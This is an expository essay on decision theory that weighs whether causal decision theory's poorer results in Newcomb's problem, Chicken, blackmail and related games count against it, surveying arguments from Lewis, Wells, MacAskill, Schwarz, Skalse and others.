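Critics and defenders of CDT mostly agree about who gets more in these games, but disagree about whether the results count against CDT. A driver whose policy is to go straight does better against a good predictor than a CDT driver who swerves, and a program that refuses blackmail does better than one that pays.

### The argument from results

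In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box usually leave with $1,000,000 and people who take both usually leave with $1,000. One-boxers ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they're so smart. They argue that CDT must be mistaken if people who follow it predictably end up with less than people who don't. Lewis's *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* describes the Prisoner's Dilemma as two Newcomb problems side by side, so one-boxers can ask the same question of a CDT agent who defects against her twin and gets 1 instead of 2.

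Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, points out that one version of the argument assumes its conclusion. It compares the average returns on one-boxing and two-boxing, but those averages are the values that evidential decision theory gives the two acts, and causal decision theorists deny that people should choose by them. According to a better version, the best explanation for the gap in wealth is that one-boxers choose rationally and two-boxers don't.

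Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), replied that two-boxers never had any choice about whether to get the million, because it wasn't there when they chose, and that they took all the money that was there. He agreed with Gibbard and Harper that if someone predicts behaviour well and rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. James Joyce later defended a similar reply, which Skalse summarises in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (2021). Joyce's point is that the two kinds of agent have different options. A typical one-boxer could have had $1,001,000 but takes $1,000,000, while a typical two-boxer can get only $1,000 or nothing, and takes the $1,000.

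The same reply works for Chicken. If the opponent foresaw that a CDT driver would swerve, he is already going straight, so she takes −1 by swerving rather than −10 by going straight. A driver with a firm policy of going straight meets an opponent who is swerving, so she can get 0 by swerving or +1 by going straight. Each driver chooses the better of her two options. The reply doesn't cover the Adversarial Offer, in which a CDT agent usually pays $1 for an empty box when she could have kept her dollar.

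Wells supports the reply with *Bluecomb*, which has the same two boxes as Newcomb's problem, but an observer puts the million in the opaque box only for people who seem to have blue eyes. Suppose blue-eyed people tend to take one box and everyone else tends to take both. The one-boxers get much richer, but nobody would conclude that they chose well, since each of them passed up $1,000. Wells argues that if Newcomb's predictor works from a brain scan, having the right kind of brain is like having blue eyes.

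Lewis nevertheless admitted that his reply wouldn't persuade a one-boxer. By EDT's standard, a choice that the agent expects to bring a million is rational for that reason. If a predictor announced that he would reward whichever choice was irrational by that standard, his announcement would make the choice rational by the same standard, so he couldn't carry out his plan. A one-boxer can therefore consistently deny that a predictor could knowingly enrich the irrational. Lewis called this a standoff, and Bales (2018), in *Richness and rationality*, also holds that the argument from results doesn't settle the debate.

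### When do results count?

Good results must sometimes be evidence of good choices. Wells proposes that they are evidence when everyone has had an equal opportunity to succeed, and describes a problem that meets this condition in which evidential decision theory does worse than causal decision theory.

A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or pointlessly pay $3,000 for it. A predictor has forecast her choice and set a light. The light is on if the box holds the cheque and he expects her to take it for free, and off if it holds the bill and he expects her to pay. Otherwise he tosses a coin to set the light. She can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

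The table gives EDT's values once she has seen the light, assuming a perfect predictor.

| | Pay for the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

An EDT agent would pay for the box whatever the light showed. She can work this out beforehand, and expects to lose $2,000 if she looks. She therefore pays the $2,000 fee to avoid looking, takes the box for free and makes a net loss of $1,000 on average. A CDT agent looks at the light, ignores it, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. The EDT agent can't complain that she had worse boxes, because a coin toss determined what was in them.

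This is a good argument against EDT, but an agent who follows FDT and chooses a whole policy takes the box for free too. Wells's standard also makes it very hard for CDT to lose. If agents face the same circumstances equally often whatever they choose, Lewis's formula for CDT gives each act's average payoff, so a CDT agent with accurate beliefs will always do at least as well as anyone else in a single choice. A critic who doesn't already accept CDT therefore has little reason to accept that standard as the only fair one.

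In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow (2021) offers a different causal standard, under which the sign of rationality is how much wealth people create in the long run, not how much they have. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing adds $1,000 to what the person would otherwise have had, while one-boxing adds nothing.

### A rational act and a rational disposition

A causal decision theorist can accept that it would be better to be a one-boxer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that CDT can recommend preparing for Newcomb's problem by developing a disposition to take one box, and still call taking one box irrational. Someone who takes both boxes may have prepared badly, but she makes the right choice given the situation she is now in.

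William MacAskill applies this idea to games in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He suggests using CDT to evaluate everything, including acts, characters and rules. Defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma can then be the right act even though the right character is a cooperative one, because other people can often recognise cooperative people and treat them better. Gauthier defended constrained maximisation by arguing that useful dispositions make the acts they produce rational, but MacAskill evaluates acts and dispositions separately.

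This distinction protects CDT as a theory of which act is rational, but someone building an AI system still has to choose its dispositions. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz agrees that an engineer should consider which situations a system's dispositions will get it into. He would still build a CDT agent, but one that cares about other people and has a vengeful streak.

Such an agent cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma without changing her decision rule. If she values her partner's payoff as much as her own, cooperating is worth 4 to her if he cooperates and 3 if he defects, while defecting is worth 3 if he cooperates and 2 if he defects. Similarly, a blackmail victim who would rather be ruined than give in will refuse to pay, and a blackmailer who foresees this will leave her alone.

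A comment on Schwarz's post objects that this confuses an agent's goals with her strategy for achieving them. The agent succeeds partly because she now wants something else. The change can also harm her. A driver so proud that she would rather crash than swerve will crash into a car that nobody is steering, while an FDT driver would swerve.

### Can one rule out rigged tests?

Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT does best in fair problems, which don't reward people for how they decide. *Functional Decision Theory* gives an example of an unfair problem, in which a predictor gives money only to people who always pick the act whose name comes first in the alphabet. Yudkowsky and Soares count Newcomb's problem as fair because its predictor responds only to whether people will take one box, not to how they decide.

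By this standard, most of the games in which CDT loses are fair. In Chicken, an opponent who goes straight because he foresees that a driver will swerve would do the same against anyone he expected to swerve. A blackmailer who threatens only those who will pay is also responding to what his victims would do. Someone who would refuse is never threatened, so she never actually refuses, and the case counts as fair only because the standard covers what an agent would do as well as what she does.

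The ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma is a less clear case. Two FDT copies do twice as well as two CDT agents who are sure of each other's defection, but this comparison changes both players' decision theory. A CDT agent who switched to FDT on her own would gain nothing if her partner remained certain that she would defect. A game between a CDT player and an FDT player, in which they score 10 and 23 respectively, is a better test because the FDT player wins as a result of what her partner foresees her doing.

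The next table compares Yudkowsky and Soares's standard with Wells's.

| Case | Payoffs depend only on what the agent does or would do | Agents who choose differently face the same circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Bluecomb | No | No |
| Newcomb's problem | Yes | No |
| Chicken, opponent who predicts | Yes | No |
| Chicken, opponent committed regardless | Yes | Yes |
| Ten rounds against tit for tat | Yes | Yes |
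| Counterfactual Blackmail | Yes | No |

In the two cases that meet both standards, CDT and FDT agents do equally well. To count the other cases against CDT, a critic has to hold the agent responsible for the opponent's prediction. Schwarz objects that causal decision theorists will refuse to do this and will call Newcomb's problem unfair, because the payoff also depends on the contents of the opaque box, which the agent can't control. He thinks FDT does better in "fair" problems only if one defines fairness in a way that already favours FDT.

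FDT can also lose in problems that seem to meet its own standard. Skalse describes an agent who must choose either a transparent box containing $1,000 or an opaque box. The agent knows that the opaque box is empty if a certain decision theory permits taking it, and otherwise contains $2,000. If the theory is FDT, an FDT agent works out that the opaque box would be empty if she took it, so she takes the $1,000. A CDT agent can work out that FDT recommends the transparent box, so she takes the opaque one and gets $2,000.

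Whoever fills the boxes needs to know what FDT recommends, but not who will choose or how they will choose. Every agent faces the same boxes, so the loser can't use Joyce's reply that the agents had different options. Skalse uses the same construction against any decision theory, which suggests that no theory can do at least as well as every other in all fair problems.

A comment on Schwarz's post gives a more everyday example. Alice pays Fred $20 on Monday, and on Friday she asks for $9 back. She truthfully tells him that she would have paid him only $10 if she hadn't worked out that FDT would recommend returning the money. If Fred follows FDT, he returns the $9 and keeps $11, because he thinks refusing would have left him with $10. If he follows CDT, he keeps all $20.

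Yudkowsky and Soares call a similar game unfair to FDT. They say that the right comparison is with a matching game that is unfair to CDT, but admit that they have no general method for finding such a game. Skalse considers another defence, that the FDT and CDT agents face different problems because each knows which theory she follows and so has different beliefs. But two agents who know their own theories also have different beliefs in Newcomb's problem, because each can infer what is probably in the opaque box. An FDT supporter who used this defence would therefore have to let CDT supporters use it too.

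### Refusing to pay a dollar

Schwarz finds FDT's advice "insane" in some cases. Suppose a blackmailer can ruin someone by revealing a secret, but asks for only $1 and will never return. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay. FDT may tell her to refuse, because people who would refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz replies that she has already been blackmailed, so she can no longer avoid it.

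Whether an FDT agent refuses to pay depends on how often the blackmailer mistakenly threatens people who would refuse. Suppose he always threatens people who would pay, has probability *e* of threatening someone who would refuse, and being ruined is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Refusing then costs 1,000,000*e* dollars on average. In *Functional Decision Theory*'s version, he demands $1,000, so an FDT agent refuses if *e* is below 0.1%. At 0.09%, refusing costs her $900 on average. If he demands only $1, she refuses only if *e* is below one in a million.

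One commenter accused Schwarz of overlooking that FDT would pay a small demand from a less reliable blackmailer. Schwarz agreed but replied that FDT still recommends refusing if the blackmailer is reliable enough. An FDT agent who is then threatened loses $1,000,000 to save $1. FDT agents do better on average across everyone the blackmailer might have threatened, while CDT agents do better among those he threatens. Schwarz thinks the second comparison is a better test of a decision theory, though he says he can't prove it.

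In another of his cases, *Procreation*, a man is deciding whether to have a child. He is sure a child would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he might not exist, so FDT recommends that he have a child. A CDT agent in his position would remain childless and have a better life.

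Some commenters object that the story is inconsistent, because each generation would need a parent who had made the same sacrifice for the same reason. Schwarz answers that the man only needs to believe that his father probably faced the same choice. Another commenter says the comparison is unfair, because the FDT agent is choosing between a miserable life and no life at all. But the man already exists when he chooses, and CDT and FDT disagree about whether he should ignore that.

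### Choosing the bomb

MacAskill gives a more extreme case, *Bomb*. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free, but she can see a bomb in it that will burn her to death. A long-dead predictor simulated her and would have put the bomb there only if the simulation took the right-hand box. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and left a note with the prediction that the agent would take the right-hand box. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction.

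According to MacAskill, FDT implies that she should take the bomb. A policy of going right always costs $100. A policy of going left costs nothing unless the predictor makes a mistake, so going right is the better policy only if dying is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. But she knows that if she goes left, the predictor has made a mistake and she is certain to die. MacAskill argues that any plausible theory must satisfy what he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*, the principle that an agent who is certain what each act will bring her should choose the one that brings her the most.

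The principle also forbids paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, so anyone who thinks the traveller should pay must reject or restrict the principle. The sacrifice in *Bomb* is much harder to accept because the agent gives up her life rather than $1,000, but the reasoning is the same.

In a comment on the critique, the researcher Abram Demski defends FDT's advice. He argues that a decision problem should include the process that puts people in front of the boxes, and that the best policy is the one with the highest expected value before that process begins. By this standard, an agent who takes the left box does better in all but one of a trillion trillion cases.

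MacAskill objects that people shouldn't choose by what they believed beforehand. Someone who thought she preferred avocado sandwiches but has since found she prefers hummus should choose hummus. Demski replies that a policy can take such discoveries into account. Even by her original beliefs, choosing whichever sandwich she turns out to like is better than always choosing avocado. The reply works for sandwiches because nobody predicted what she would do after tasting them, whereas in *Bomb*, what someone would do after seeing the bomb may have affected whether it is there.

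Another commenter notes that the case doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If it saw no bomb, the predictor learned nothing about what the agent would do on seeing one, so going right doesn't affect the prediction and FDT allows it. If the simulation did see a bomb, the agent may be the simulation herself. In that case, going left would save the real agent $100, but someone who cares only about herself would still go right in case she is real. The commenter thinks updateless decision theory can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it makes an agent care about her copies. A reply adds that even a selfish person would have wanted to commit to going left before she saw the boxes.

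The FDT driver who knowingly crashes into a car with no steering wheel is a less exotic example of the same conflict.

### What counts as a prediction?

MacAskill also argues that FDT often fails to recommend one-boxing. Suppose the predictor knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. He isn't running the agent's decision procedure or anything like it, so FDT would probably treat the connection between his prediction and her choice as a coincidence and recommend taking both boxes. This predictor could gradually become more sophisticated until he modelled the agent's reasoning. MacAskill finds it implausible that one tiny change along the way should reverse what she ought to do.

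He doubts that there is always a fact about whether two systems run the same procedure. Suppose a foreign calculator puts a minus sign in front of every answer that would be positive on an ordinary one, and leaves it off every answer that would be negative. The two calculators compute different functions if the sign has its usual meaning, but the same function if people in that country use it to mark positive numbers. FDT's advice could therefore depend on how somebody chooses to read the symbols.

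These objections are much more serious for people, whose opponents usually rely on rough impressions, than for a program whose opponent runs an exact copy of its code.

### Does the theory change the prediction?

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that people often say one decision theory does better than another without defining "better". He proposes treating the decision theory itself as a variable. A policy-maker who could change how everyone makes decisions, perhaps through education, would ask what average payoff each theory would cause.

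Suppose the transparent box in Newcomb's problem contains *x* dollars and the opaque box contains *z* dollars or nothing. Let Δ be how much more likely the predictor is to expect two-boxing if people follow CDT than if they follow EDT. Switching everyone from EDT to CDT gains each of them *x* from the transparent box and loses them *z*Δ on average from the opaque one. CDT therefore does better if

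Δ < x/z

With the usual amounts, the threshold is 0.1 percentage points. If the predictor uses only age, sex and education, the switch doesn't affect the prediction and CDT does better. If he also uses eye movements or brain activity, which a person's decision theory might affect, EDT could easily do better. The calculation assumes that agents have accurate beliefs and that the predictor is good enough for EDT to recommend one box.

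Sjölander leaves interactions between agents to future research, but the same comparison is easy to make for the games here. The table shows how much using a different theory would have to change the other side's behaviour before it did better than using CDT.

| Game | Choice under CDT | Alternative | Change needed in the other side's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take one box | 0.1 points more likely to fill the box |
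| Counterfactual Blackmail | Pay | Refuse | 33 points less likely to threaten |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, one round | Defect | Cooperate | 50 points more likely to cooperate |
| Chicken | Swerve | Go straight | 82 points less likely to go straight |

The figures for blackmail and Chicken assume that the blackmailer always threatens a CDT agent and that the other driver always goes straight against one. Newcomb's problem is a poor guide to how well CDT does in these games, because CDT agents do worse there even if the predictor is barely better than chance. In Chicken, giving up CDT helps only if the opponent can predict very accurately what the driver will do.

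*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) asks instead what a person should do once she faces the boxes, and argues that the answer depends on how the predictor works. EDT recommends taking one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, and he could be that accurate using ordinary statistics about things like people's age and school grades. The paper argues that people should then take both boxes, because they have plenty of time to think after he has filled them and nothing they think can change what is inside. Near-perfect prediction, it argues, would require simulating a person's thoughts, and CDT would then recommend taking one box because she might be the simulation.

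If the predictor relies on age and education, both papers favour CDT and two-boxing. If he simulates people's thoughts, CDT and EDT both recommend one box, so neither theory has an advantage. The papers differ if the predictor reads brain activity without simulating anyone. By Sjölander's measure, EDT may be the better theory to teach people, but *When to take one box, when to take two* would still tell someone in front of the boxes to take both. These answers are consistent, because a theory can be worth replacing before the prediction and still give the right advice after it.

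*When to take one box, when to take two* also recommends defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma, on the usual assumptions about what the players want. It compares the game to an "impersonal" version of Newcomb's problem where, according to the paper, the case for following CDT is easier to see.

In Chicken, an opponent who judges drivers only by their age and sex will treat a young woman the same way whichever theory she follows, so following CDT doesn't put her at a disadvantage. If he can read her character accurately, replacing CDT with a firm policy would help her, but only if she did so before he read her character.
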